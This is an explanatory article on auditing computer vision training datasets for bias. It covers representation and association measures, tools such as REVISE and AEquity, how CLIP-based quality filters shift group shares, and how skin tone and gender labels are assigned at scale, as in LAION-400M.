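# Auditing image training sets for bias: what the tools can and cannot detect

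## What a dataset bias audit is

Computer vision models learn from large collections of images and pick up regularities in them, including ones the builders never noticed. A dataset audit systematically examines the images, labels and captions in such a collection, not the finished model. An auditor looking for bias asks who and what appears in the images, which things often appear together, and whether the labels are as reliable for one group of people as for another.

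Image datasets need auditing but are hard to audit. A table of numbers can leave out a person's ethnicity or age, but a photograph of a face shows cues to both even if nobody recorded them, as Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes (2025) point out in *Fairness is in the details*. The largest datasets also hold billions of images, too many for anyone to look through.

### What the collections contain and how models use them

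The older kind of training set pairs every image with a class label from a fixed list. The most used version of ImageNet, the best-known example, has more than a million images in 1,000 classes. For each image, a classifier in training scores every class, compares the scores with the label, and adjusts its weights slightly so that the labeled class scores higher next time. The label is its only guidance and doesn't indicate which part of the image should determine the class.

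Newer sets pair images with text from the web, usually a caption or description that appeared beside the picture. OpenAI trained its original CLIP models on 400 million such pairs, and Google's WebLI set holds 10 billion, in 109 languages, according to *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026). CLIP is a vision-language model with one network for images and another for text. Each network converts its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that works like a position on a map. Training moves an image's embedding closer to that of its own caption and farther from those of other captions. A user can then sort photographs by finding which of several phrases, such as "a photo of a doctor" and "a photo of a nurse", has the embedding nearest to each photograph's. Because captions take the place of labels, the habits of the people who wrote them influence the embeddings.

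Image generators also learn mostly from captioned pictures. In diffusion, the common method, the trainer adds random noise to a picture and teaches a network to remove it, with the caption as a hint. The trained network can then gradually turn pure noise into a new picture, guided by a caption. The picture it produces for "nurse" depends on which pictures had that word in their captions during training.

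Auditors can also use embeddings to group a million unlabelled photographs by content. The network DINOv2, for example, is trained without labels or captions to give nearly the same embedding to different crops and recolourings of one picture. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (Saleknia and Sabokrou, 2026) describes a resulting space where dogs lie close to other dogs, and dog breeds lie nearer to wolves than to birds. But DINOv2 learned from 142 million web images, and it may not capture distinctions that are rare in them.

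### Four things that go by the name of bias

Suppose someone collects 1,000 photographs, each showing one person, and labels each photograph "doctor" or "nurse".

| | Doctor | Nurse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 450 | 60 | 510 |
| Women | 150 | 340 | 490 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

Men make up 51% of the people in this image set, so anyone who checks only the overall gender shares will see nothing wrong. Representation skew is the difference between groups' overall shares and a chosen standard, and this set has almost none for gender.

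Gender and job are strongly associated in this set, which means that they appear together in some combinations more or less often than their separate frequencies would lead you to expect. If they were unrelated, 51% of the 600 doctors, or 306, would be men, but 450 are. The odds that a man in the set is a doctor are 450 to 60, or 7.5, and the odds for a woman are 150 to 340, or 0.44. The first figure is 17 times the second. Statisticians call this number the odds ratio, and a value of 1 would mean no association. A program that guessed doctor for every man and nurse for every woman would label 790 of the 1,000 pictures correctly.

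An association between the label and some attribute (a recorded or inferred property of the image, such as a person's gender or the camera) is a spurious correlation when it may not hold where people will use the model. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses a common example, photographs of landbirds and waterbirds, to separate two origins of these correlations. Waterbirds spend more time in front of water, so the link between background and class comes from the world. If only the waterbird pictures carried a photographer's signature, that link would come from the way somebody collected the images. Either one can become a shortcut, where the model relies on the water or the signature instead of the bird. Whether a correlation is spurious depends on the task, since someone who wants to sort the birds by habitat needs the background.

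The last fault is in the labels, when annotators make more mistakes for one group than for another. In *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned*, Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues (2026) examined SkinCon, a dermatology set whose labels record visible signs such as erythema, or reddening. Among patients with the same disease, the odds that an annotator had marked erythema were about a sixth as high for dark skin as for light (odds ratio 0.17). Some of that gap could be real, since reddening may be fainter on dark skin. But for some images, a dermatologist's caption mentions erythema and the SkinCon label marks it as absent. A model trained on the labels reproduced the pattern on new images, and three programs for detecting label errors were worse at finding the missing erythema labels than a baseline that used only the disease.

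These faults can produce identical tables. If annotators took 40 women doctors in scrubs for nurses, the 340 in the table would really be 300, and no amount of counting would reveal it. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, give the problem a formal shape for medical images. They split an image *x* into the features that the disease causes, *x_Z*, and the features that reveal the patient's group, *x_A*. A dataset is unbiased if, for a label *y*,

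p(y | x_Z) = p(y | x_Z, x_A),

that is, if the group features add nothing to the prediction once the disease features are known. Three things can break the equality. The disease may look different in different groups, for instance because doctors in one region refer patients for a scan at a later stage. It may be more common in one group, for instance because of unequal access to care. Or the labels may follow different rules, as when a language model extracts them from radiology reports and does so less well in some languages. Each calls for a different remedy, so an auditor who has found a link between group and label has still to find out which of the three produced it.

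### Auditing the data and auditing the model

A model audit examines a trained model rather than its training data. The auditor runs the model on test images and compares its outputs between groups, or checks whether it relies on the wrong cues. The most famous example is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that classify faces by gender. According to *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), itself a model audit of two image generators, the programs were almost perfectly accurate for lighter-skinned men but had error rates above 30% for darker-skinned women. Newer models still show such gaps. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* covers 194 of these models, with up to 3.6 billion parameters. In medicine, *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compares how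 often a chest X-ray model missed findings in women and in men. The gap was larger than 5% for 31 of the 48 findings examined.

A dataset audit of the invented photographs would show that 88% of the men and 31% of the women are labeled doctor. A model audit would test a classifier trained on those photographs by counting how many new pictures of women doctors it labels as nurses. The dataset result suggests how the classifier might behave but doesn't settle it, because the classifier might have learned to rely on stethoscopes and name badges rather than gender.

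There are two reasons to audit the data as well as the model. The first is that problems are best dealt with early. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) argues that the best opportunity to deal with such risks comes before anyone trains or evaluates a model. Its method gives each attribute two scores, one for how much it tells you about the label and one for how well a network can read it off the image. High scores are hypotheses for later model audits to test. The second reason is that test data can hide the bias. If the builder sets aside part of the doctor and nurse collection for testing, the program that looks only at gender will score about 79% there too, and that score won't show that it relies on gender.

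### Measurement, reference, judgement

An auditor can judge whether a measurement shows bias only by comparing it with a reference distribution, the proportions the auditor chooses as the standard. If a quarter of the doctors in an image set are women, that is half the share they would have in an equal split, but it matches the share in a country where a quarter of doctors are women. The same count can therefore pass or fail depending on the reference distribution.

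In their audit of face datasets, Lafargue and colleagues tested gender against an even split but age and skin type against worldwide figures, because equal shares would have made little sense for those attributes. Choosing a standard is also difficult for medical sets. *Apples-to-Apples* compares five conditions in two public chest X-ray collections, CheXpert and NIH ChestX-ray14, and all five are more frequent in CheXpert. Reweighting CheXpert to match the age and sex mix of the NIH set reduced the gaps by between a quarter and two-fifths. For edema (fluid in the lungs), the reduction was 31.9%, so age and sex leave about two-thirds of the difference unexplained.

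A dataset that matches the population can still have too few examples of a small group. In *Representation Bias in Data* (2021), Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues imagine a medical dataset drawn from an adult population that is 5% pregnant. Even if the dataset matches that share exactly, a model may do badly on pregnant patients because it was trained on so few. An auditor who cares about accuracy for every group might want the dataset to have a much higher share of pregnant patients than the population does.

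Someone has to judge whether a difference matters. Lafargue and colleagues define bias as a statistically significant difference between distributions, but significance depends heavily on the number of images. A share of 51% men among 1,000 photographs is well within what chance would produce from an even split. Among a million photographs, the same share is 20 standard deviations from an even split, but it is no more or less harmful. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), who built the auditing tool REVISE, leave the verdict to the user for this reason. Jones and Glocker go further and argue that every measure of bias depends on assumptions about how the data came about and on an ethical choice about which links a model may use, because opposing causal explanations can fit the same dataset equally well. The link between gender and job in the invented table is useful to a historian who trains a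 model to describe the workforce, but it is a defect for a hospital that wants its door system to recognise doctors.

### Telling datasets apart

The attempt to measure dataset bias in vision began with *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011). Torralba and Efros noted that checking a dataset properly would mean comparing it with the real visual world, but any sample of that world would be another dataset, possibly with biases of its own. So they compared twelve datasets with each other. If all twelve were fair samples of the same world, it should be hard to tell which one a picture came from.

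Torralba and Efros drew 1,000 images from each of twelve commonly used image sets, trained a simple classifier to identify which set an image came from, and tested it on new images. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training data. Differences in subject matter, such as city streets versus countryside, don't fully explain this result. When they cropped out only the cars from five of the sets, a classifier still identified the source of 61% of them, compared with 20% for guessing. One set leaned towards side views of cars, and another towards racing cars.

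This had practical consequences. A program that learned to recognise images with cars from one set scored 53.4% on average when they tested it on that set and 27.5% on the others. (The measure was average precision, which rewards ranking true examples above false ones.) The loss was not universal, since two of the sets were so easy that some programs for recognising people did better away from home. Torralba and Efros traced the differences to four sources:

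- selection, or which pictures the makers gathered
- capture, such as photographers' habit of putting the object in the centre
- labels, where one annotator writes "grass" and another "lawn"
- the negative set, meaning the images that stand for everything else

Pictures that don't contain the object are easy to overlook. A program learning to find boats needs many pictures of rivers and lakes without boats, or it may learn to find water instead.

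Liu and He (2024) repeated the experiment in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, after a decade in which researchers had built far larger and supposedly more varied collections. They trained a modern network on a million images from each of three collections: YFCC (100 million photographs from Flickr), CC (12 million captioned images from the internet) and DataComp (a billion images from a general web crawl). The network identified the source of new images with 84.7% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty machine learning researchers averaged 45.4% on the same task. As a control, Liu and He split one collection at random into three parts, and the network did no better than chance at matching new images to their part.

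Liu and He thought that much of what the network had learned was image content, because accuracy mostly stayed above 75% after they blurred the images or changed their colours. Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) tested this in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* by reducing the images to simpler forms. A model identified the source dataset 63.8% of the time from one-sentence descriptions alone, and a network did so 73.2% of the time from bare outlines of the objects.

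Saleknia and Sabokrou suggest a more mundane reason that networks can tell the three collections apart. The collections store images at different sizes, and resizing them to a common format leaves traces that a network can detect. They made 1,000 meaningless textures at 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp, and gave them to networks trained to identify which collection an image came from. The networks assigned between 746 and 831 of them to DataComp. When Saleknia and Sabokrou instead clustered DINOv2 embeddings into three groups without using the collection labels, the groups matched the collections only 47% of the time.

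Both sides are partly right. A written description carries hardly any trace of how a picture was resized, so the 63.8% is good evidence that the contents differ. Saleknia and Sabokrou themselves found people and interiors prominent in CC, product shots in DataComp and outdoor scenes in YFCC. Their 47% shows that the images don't divide mainly by source, but it doesn't show that the contents are alike. The 84.7%, however, can no longer be used as a measure of how far the contents differ, because it partly reflects the pixel dimensions of the original images.

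Liu and He distinguish their notion of bias from social bias. A collection of furniture photographs, for example, covers very little of the world but contains hardly any stereotypes about people. The reverse case matters more to someone auditing for harm. If women make up the same majority of nurses in all three web collections, that fact doesn't help tell the collections apart, so a test of this sort will miss it.

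## Counting who and what is in the images

Counting can catch a skew that every collection shares, but only once the auditor has chosen something to count against.

### One count, three standards

Take a group *g*, such as women. If n(g) of the N people in a dataset belong to it, its share is p(g) = n(g)/N. The auditor also picks a reference share q(g), and the representation skew for the group is

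p(g) − q(g).

The ratio p(g)/q(g) is often more useful, because a gap of two percentage points is trivial for a group with half of the images and serious for one that should have 3% of them. To get a single figure for all groups, an auditor can add up the differences, ignoring their signs, and halve the total:

D = ½ Σ |p(g) − q(g)|.

D is the smallest fraction of the images that the builder would have to replace to match the reference exactly. In the invented set of 1,000 doctors and nurses, D for gender against equal shares is 1%, because replacing ten men with ten women would make the numbers equal. But the four combinations of gender and job make up 45%, 15%, 6% and 34% of the photographs, so D for those groups against equal quarters is 29%.

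The reference matters as much as the grouping. Suppose that 25% of the country's doctors are women and 12% of its nurses are men, while the hospital that wants the door system has 45% women among its doctors and only 5% men among its nurses. (These figures are as invented as the photographs.) The ratios p(g)/q(g) come out like this:

| | Share in the set | Against equal shares | Against the country | Against the hospital's staff |
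|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women among doctors | 25% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Men among nurses | 15% | 0.30 | 1.25 | 3.00 |

The 60 photographs of men who are nurses are less than a third of the number needed for equal shares and three times the number needed to match the hospital's staff. The last column is the right comparison if the hospital wants to estimate how often the door will fail on an average day, because the door system will serve that staff. But removing 40 of the 60 photographs to match the staff would leave too few for the model, as with the pregnant patients.

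Some measures have a reference built in. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a bias-checking service called SageMaker Clarify, and AWS's *Class Imbalance (CI)* gives its formula for comparing the sizes of two groups, *a* and *d*:

CI = (n_a − n_d) / (n_a + n_d).

The doctors in the invented set score 0.5 and the nurses −0.7 when men are group *a*. Zero means equal numbers of men and women, so treating zero as "balanced" assumes that equal shares are the right standard. AWS warns that values near 1 or −1 carry a substantial risk of biased predictions, but a set of nurses with the same share of men as the hospital's nursing staff would score −0.9.

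Whether a count of objects or weather shows a skew also depends on what it is compared with. Wang and colleagues point out that ImageNet's builders aimed for roughly equal numbers of each object, while the builders of SUN, a collection of scenes, kept the natural pattern of a few common objects and many rare ones. In the driving set BDD100K, snow appears in 10% of the New York images and 0.3% of the Northern California images. Whether either percentage is too high or too low depends on where the cars will drive.

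### How REVISE works

REVISE, which Wang and colleagues at Princeton published in 2020 and extended in 2021, automates much of this counting. The user supplies a folder of images and any existing annotations. The tool runs as a Jupyter notebook, an interactive document that combines code and charts. It runs on the user's own machine, so private images stay there.

The available annotations determine what can be counted. The object metrics need labels and, for size, the boxes annotators drew around each object. The person metrics need labels for gender, skin tone or some other grouping, and the geography metrics need place names or GPS coordinates. Trained models fill some of the gaps: one classifies the scene, one identifies the language of a caption, and others turn image regions into embeddings. These models make mistakes. For example, the best scene classifier ranked the correct scene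 first out of 365 only 55% of the time, so Wang and colleagues used 16 broad groups instead, such as "sports fields" or "home or hotel".

REVISE measures object size as the fraction of the image that each object fills, then sorts all the objects in the dataset by size into five bins with equal numbers of objects. In COCO, a widely used set of everyday scenes, the top bin starts at 9.3% of the image area. It holds 77% of the airplanes and 73% of the pizzas, compared with 20% of objects overall. COCO has more airplanes on the ground, close to the camera, than in the sky. Recognition accuracy depends heavily on size, and a model trained on COCO gets few examples of distant airplanes. REVISE also suggests searches for finding more images of the underrepresented sizes. Small airplanes in COCO tend to appear with surfboards, for example, so a search for "airplane and surfboard" is more likely to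 find them than a search for "airplane" alone.

Other object metrics cover how often objects appear, whether the same object has two labels, which objects appear together and in what settings. Annotators often labeled the same object as both a doughnut and a bagel. People appear in 43% of COCO's food images, but in 15% of those with broccoli and 56% of those with hot dogs. The measure of how varied a class looks is the weakest because it relies on embeddings that barely separate the classes. Two objects of the same class were 5.91 units apart on average and two unrelated objects were 6.48 apart, with a standard deviation of 1.44.

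REVISE's person metrics include how much of the image someone fills and how far they are from its centre. In COCO, men filled 27% of the image on average and women 14%, and people with darker skin tended to be smaller and nearer the edge. Simple counts would miss these differences because they treat a woman in the background the same as a man in the foreground. REVISE also measures the distance between a person and an object, scaled by their sizes, as a rough sign of whether the two are interacting. In OpenImages, another large labeled set, men and women appeared with an organ about equally often, but the men were more often playing it. Wang and colleagues checked this proxy by hand on six kinds of object and found it right for 67% to 88% of the examples. Those figures are somewhat optimistic because they tuned the distance cut-off on the same examples. The gender comparisons also depend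 on labels that annotators sometimes guessed when people were too small to make out.

Wang and colleagues analysed the geography of YFCC100m, a collection of Flickr images. It has far too many images from the United States relative to population and very few from Africa. They estimate that in about 47% of its 196 countries, especially poorer ones, visitors took most of the photographs. They relied mainly on a program that identified the language of each picture's text, since text in something other than a national language suggested a visitor. This proxy is crude, because a Cambodian who tags pictures in English for a wider audience could easily be counted as a tourist. Wang and colleagues worried that visitors' photographs would give a stereotyped view of a country, but they found no notable differences between locals' and tourists' pictures. The estimate is still useful to anyone who wants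 images taken by the people who live in a place, but it isn't evidence that the pictures misrepresent it.

REVISE reports such patterns, but the user has to judge whether they show bias. The tag "mosque" is 30 times as common among Iran's images as among those of other countries, and "wildlife" is 86 times as common among Kiribati's. Iran may simply have more mosques, but checking this would require a count of buildings from another source, because the ratios only compare tags. A dataset with thousands of labels and several groups also yields tens of thousands of comparisons, and some of them will look significant by chance. Wang and colleagues picked out the interesting results by hand.

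### Other tools and their upkeep

Wang and colleagues had last changed REVISE's public code in August 2022, according to a listing from November 2024. Google introduced the most similar tool, Know Your Data, in 2021, and Google Research's *A Dataset Exploration Case Study with Know Your Data* demonstrated it on COCO's captions. According to the software firm Open Sistemas, users could filter and group images and look for correlations between annotations, including labels that Google's own image-recognition service added automatically. The tool worked only with image sets in Google's TensorFlow catalogue, so builders couldn't load a collection they were still assembling. Its repository, PAIR-code's *Know Your Data* (2021), was also last changed in 2022, in October, and is now a read-only archive.

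AWS closed SageMaker Clarify to new customers on 30 July 2026 and plans no new features, although existing customers can keep using it. AWS's *Pre-training Bias Metrics* lists eight measures for use before training. Only class imbalance measures group sizes, and the other seven compare the labels that two groups received. If "doctor" is the favourable label in the invented set, the difference in proportions of labels is 88.2% − 30.6%, or 0.58. With only two labels, total variation distance and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov measure also come to 0.58, so a report that flags all three may contain only one finding. Clarify's closure matters little for image audits, because its measures need a table in which someone has already recorded each person's group. AWS's *Clarify availability change* also advises users to reproduce the measures with ordinary data software, since they are plain arithmetic on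 counts.

*AI Fairness 360* (2018) introduced IBM's toolkit, which combines bias metrics with explanations and algorithms for reducing bias. *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022) counts more than 71 metrics and nine such algorithms. Wang and colleagues object that the toolkit examines a dataset by first training a model on it. However, Trusted-AI's code repository, *AIF360*, lists metrics for datasets as well as models, and comparing label rates between groups needs no model. The toolkit can't count anything in images until someone turns them into a table. Trusted-AI last changed the code in November 2025 and had 210 open issues. The newest release in piwheels' mid-2025 listing for the *aif360* package dates from April 2024.

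MAI-BIAS, from the EU-funded project MAMMOth, is the most active of these projects. CORDIS, the EU's research portal, describes it as an open-source toolkit with connections to AI Fairness 360. MAMMOth's *Our Analysis* includes a sample report on news coverage of the 2026 war on Iran. The toolkit can examine overlapping groups such as Black women, but according to MAMMOth's *Fairness Analysis Examples*, its check for a specific bias takes a predictive model along with the dataset, which makes it closer to a model audit.

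FiftyOne, a related tool from Voxel51, is mainly for browsing images with their labels and finding near-duplicates and probable labelling mistakes. Hugging Face built its Data Measurements Tool for text, so it could help only with an image collection's captions. Someone starting an audit in late 2026 would probably do best to write new counting code based on REVISE's published metrics.

### Small groups and hard groups

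Accurate counts can still mislead when the groups are small. Suppose an auditor of the invented set records gender, job, skin tone on a six-point scale and age in five bands. That makes 120 combinations for 1,000 photographs, or about eight photographs each. If the set includes six dark-skinned male nurses and three of them wear scrubs, the estimated share wearing scrubs is 50%, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from 19% to 81%. With the same share among 600 photographs, the interval would be 46% to 54%. An auditor who reports every combination will therefore find many large differences, most of them noise. Dropping the small combinations reduces the noise but leaves out the people who are hardest to find in the data.

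Even large groups with equal numbers of images may not be equally easy for a model to learn, since one group's X-rays may vary more than the other's. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) presents AEquity, a method from Mount Sinai in New York that is meant to measure this difference before anyone collects the full dataset.

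Gulamali and colleagues' method starts with a small sample, here 512 X-rays from Black patients and 512 from White patients. A trained network converts each image into an embedding. A second, small network, an autoencoder, learns to compress and reconstruct the embeddings separately for each group and diagnosis. Its error falls as it trains on more images. The researchers plot the error against the number of images, fit a curve, and use its second derivative (how sharply it bends) to estimate how many images the group needs. They report the estimate as a logarithm to base 2, so a difference of one means twice as many images.

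They then repeat the calculation for both groups pooled. If pooling doesn't raise the value, they attribute the problem to sampling, which equal numbers from each group should fix. If pooling raises the value or moves it towards the harder group's value, they call the problem complexity bias and collect more data only from the disadvantaged group. Very different values for the same label suggest that the label means different things in the two groups, so the remedy is to choose another label.

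To test the advice, Gulamali and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common image network, on up to 30,000 chest X-rays with and without it. They measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the model ranks a patient with the condition above one without it (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). These are four of the nine findings:

| | White, before | Black, before | White, after | Black, after |
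|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Consolidation (lung filled with fluid or cells) | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.61 |

The gap between the groups shrank for all nine findings, by 29% to 96.5%. The reduction for atelectasis was a real success. The largest reduction, 96.5%, was for cardiomegaly, which had hardly any gap to begin with. For consolidation, the gap narrowed while the model became worse for everyone.

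The results were much less impressive with a stronger model, a vision transformer with 86 million parameters. For four of the nine findings, AEquity recommended leaving the mix of patients unchanged. The largest gap, for pneumothorax, narrowed from 7.4 points to 7.0, and accuracy fell slightly for both groups. The best result was for pneumonia, where the score for Black patients rose from 0.771 to 0.784 and the score for White patients stayed the same.

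Gulamali and colleagues applied their rule to a US health survey in a puzzling way. The AEquity value was 7.0 for White patients, 6.6 for Black patients and 7.0 for the pooled data. Under the published procedure, the next data should come from the group with the higher value, which would be White patients. They collected more from Black patients instead, and the accuracy gap shrank. AEquity's basic idea is sound, because how hard a group is to learn is a different quantity from its size. But the value depends on the network that produced the embeddings, and it doesn't show why a group is hard to learn.

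### What a quality filter removes

The builders of the largest web collections filter them automatically before anyone counts what is in them. They start with images and the alt text that web pages attach for screen readers. Much of that text is useless, so they run each pair through OpenAI's CLIP and keep it if the image and text embeddings are similar enough. DataComp starts with CommonPool, which holds 12.8 billion pairs, and a standard setting keeps the 30% with the highest similarity.

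Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, repeated this step on 12.8 million pairs and compared the pass rates of different groups. CommonPool has no record of who is in the pictures, so they inferred it from words in the captions, face-analysis software and the websites' addresses. Captions with words such as "gay", "lesbian" or "transgender" passed less often than those with other identity words. They also ran 100,000 images through Amazon's Rekognition and kept the roughly 11,000 with exactly one face. Rekognition labelled 42.1% more of these faces male than female before filtering, and 63.9% more afterwards. Hong and colleagues call this exclusion amplification, meaning that a group that already has too few images also loses a larger share of them.

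The male share of the faces went from about 59% to 62%, a smaller change than that pair of numbers suggests. A second method, which matched faces to a reference set of people who had stated their own gender, also found a lower pass rate for women (25%, against 28% for men). But when Hong and colleagues sorted the faces by race in the same way, images of White people, who made up two-thirds of the faces, passed less often than those of Black and Latino people. Images of Asian people passed least often.

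The effect on language is much larger. About 36% of the raw captions were in English, and 48% of those passed the filter, compared with 30% overall, so English makes up roughly 57% of what remains. Websites with non-Western country addresses also lost more of their images. That difference shrank, but didn't always disappear, when only English captions were compared. Some of this is expected, because OpenAI trained CLIP on English text. Hong and colleagues note that they haven't shown that CLIP excludes a group because of who is in it. Some groups' pictures may come from websites with better alt text.

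Another filter can shift the counts in the opposite direction. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) audited a program that scores pictures for beauty, which LAION used to select images that later trained early versions of Stable Diffusion. Among pictures that scored at least 6.5, captions that mentioned women were more common than expected by chance, and captions that mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people were less common. The words "whites" and "Latinos" had the same exclusion ratio, −0.95, but the first appeared in 9,617 of the remaining captions and the second in only 26, a difference that the ratio alone doesn't show.

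Taylor and colleagues also scored 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art. None from the department of African, ancient American and Oceanic art reached 6.5, while 35 European paintings did. The researchers interpret this as a bias towards Western art, and the people who supplied the training scores were mostly English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts. But the museum results are weaker evidence than they look, because none of the 30,011 Greek and Roman images reached 6.5 either, and only one of 37,709 European sculptures and decorative objects did. The program seems to score flat pictures higher than photographs of objects, and the museum's departments differ a great deal in how many flat pictures they hold.

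Filtering may also affect what models learn. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, tested 131 CLIP-style models for links between social groups and pleasant or unpleasant concepts. The choice of training set predicted the strength of those links better than the model's design did, and models trained on sets made with more sophisticated filters tended to have stronger links. This is a correlation across models that differ in many ways. *FineVision* (2025) mentions more direct evidence from 2024 that keeping only English pairs made a model worse at understanding other cultures and worse for poorer groups. The model's scores on Western-centred tests went up, so a builder who tunes the filter on those tests would miss these losses.

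Newer filters still have this weakness. *InfCLIP* (November 2026) uses an existing model's embeddings to estimate how useful each pair is for training, and warns that it may undervalue subjects the model knows poorly. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) says that a model filtering its own training data tends to keep whatever confirms what it has already learned. It counters this by mixing data and suggests setting different filter levels for different subgroups. That would require each subgroup's pass rate, which an auditor can calculate only with access to the unfiltered pool. Anyone can do this for CommonPool. OpenAI never released the original CLIP's training data, so nobody outside the company can check whether a filter that uses CLIP reproduces the mix of images CLIP learned from.

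## Labelling the people in the pictures

To count the women in an image set, an auditor has to know which people are women, and pictures from the web rarely come with that information. Someone has to add the labels, and their method determines what the count measures and how reliable it is.

### What a label records

A demographic label may record what people report about themselves, what an observer perceives, or what a program measures in the pixels. Suppose one of the doctors in the invented photographs is a woman with short hair, and an annotator labels her as a man. The label is wrong about her identity but accurately records how the annotator perceived her.

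*Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues, 2023) bases the choice between self-reported and perceived labels on what the auditor wants to know. Self-reported labels suit an audit of how a model treats people of a given identity, and perceived labels suit an audit of how it handles different appearances. Perceived labels are also better when the harm starts with someone else's perception, as when an employer prefers applicants who look lighter-skinned.

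Many perceived labels are derived from data collected for another purpose. Wang and colleagues took their gender labels for COCO from its captions, labelling an image male if at least one caption contains "man" and none contains "woman". This doesn't work for skin tone, which captions rarely mention.

Skin colour can also be computed. The usual measure is the individual typology angle,

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180/π,

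where L* is the lightness of the skin pixels on a scale from 0 to 100 and b* is how yellow they are. Lighter skin gives a larger angle. Skin with L* = 70 and b* = 15 has an angle of 53°. If the same person steps into the shade and L* drops to 60 while b* stays the same, the angle drops to 34°. The calculation is repeatable, but it measures the light as well as the skin, and Schumann and colleagues consider it less reliable for pictures taken in uncontrolled conditions.

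### The Fitzpatrick and Monk scales

Most audits of skin tone use a scale with a few steps. The dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick devised his scale to predict how skin reacts to ultraviolet light, and it takes account of hair, eyes and history of sunburn as well as skin. He later added types V and VI to the original four to cover people of Asian, Indian and African heritage, but critics still find the scale skewed towards light skin. According to *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, people with darker skin in particular see it as less inclusive than other scales. The sociologist Ellis Monk designed the Monk scale to describe appearance, and annotators match the person in the picture to one of its ten colour swatches.

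*A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) reports that critics fault the Monk scale for its limited range of tones and inconsistent colours, especially in print. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026), which introduces a dataset labelled on the Monk scale, warns that strong light can make someone at tone 10 look like tone 3. Lafargue and colleagues chose Fitzpatrick for their audit of face datasets because its types have clear definitions and because they thought Monk's ten shades would make groups hard to separate. But their three annotators, who were not experts, could hardly tell types III and IV apart, so they merged the two. The definitions also depend on more than skin colour, so some people with very light skin were labelled type II rather than type I because they had brown hair.

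Schumann, Monk and colleagues tested whether annotators can use Monk's skin tone scale consistently. They photographed 19 people in good and bad light and collected 25 ratings of each image, five each from India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana. For 18 of the 19 people, the median rating was within one step of Monk's own. Annotators in the same region agreed closely, but ratings differed between regions. In a smaller test, professional photographers in India mostly placed one person at tones 3 to 5, while those in the United States placed the same person at tones 5 to 7. An auditor who hired annotators in only one country could therefore get a consistent count that annotators in another country would not reproduce.

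The researchers advise at least ten ratings per image, two from each of five regions, particularly for difficult images. That is realistic for a few thousand pictures, but labelling 200 million people this way would take two billion ratings.

### Labelling LAION-400M

LAION-400M is a public collection of about 400 million web images with captions. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the people in the roughly 376 million image-caption pairs they could still download. They wanted to know which groups appear alongside words for crime, and whether models learn these associations.

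They began with YOLO11, a program that draws a box around each person it detects, and kept every box to which it gave a confidence of at least 0.25. They set the threshold this low because later steps could remove a false box but couldn't recover a missed person. This gave 276.8 million boxes. When a human checked 200 images, 82.5% were correct, 10% had a box around something that wasn't a person, and in 7.5% the detector had missed someone. The detection rate was about the same for men and women, and for people of different skin tones. The small differences on one test set were reversed on another.

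Girrbach and colleagues then removed every box with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels no longer matched human ones reliably below that size. This removed more than a quarter of the detected people and left 199,931,986 boxes in 107.5 million images. The cut-off is sensible, but if women and people with darker skin tend to be smaller in LAION-400M pictures, as they are in COCO, it removed a larger share of them.

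Girrbach and colleagues then built a gender classifier without paying people to label its training examples. Three language models that accept images each labelled three million boxes as male, female, mixed or unclear. The researchers picked 25,000 boxes for each label, nearly all of them ones on which three models agreed. For the "mixed" label, they replaced one model because it hardly ever used that label. They trained a version of SigLIP, a relative of CLIP, on 80% of these boxes, and it labelled 97.2% of a held-out tenth correctly. That test was easier than the real task because it contained mostly pictures on which several models had already agreed. The classifier scored 95% and 90% on two outside datasets with human labels.

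Labelling race and ethnicity took an extra step. The researchers used seven categories: Black, East Asian, Latino, Middle Eastern, South Asian, Southeast Asian and White. For each, they searched the captions for country names and related words, and sampled a million boxes from the matching images. They kept a box only if all three models chose the category that the caption suggested. They kept 33.5% of the "Black" candidates and 2.7% of the "Latino" ones. The final classifier, trained on 20,000 images per category plus as many labelled "unclear", was right 87% of the time.

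The classifier did better on Latino people than on East Asian or Southeast Asian people, probably because of how the test images were selected. The images of Latino people came from the 2.7% whom three models had all recognised as Latino, so the high score shows that the classifier can find people who match a stereotype. The score is weak evidence of how well it does on the other 97.3%, many of whom may be Latino even though the models did not all recognise them as such.

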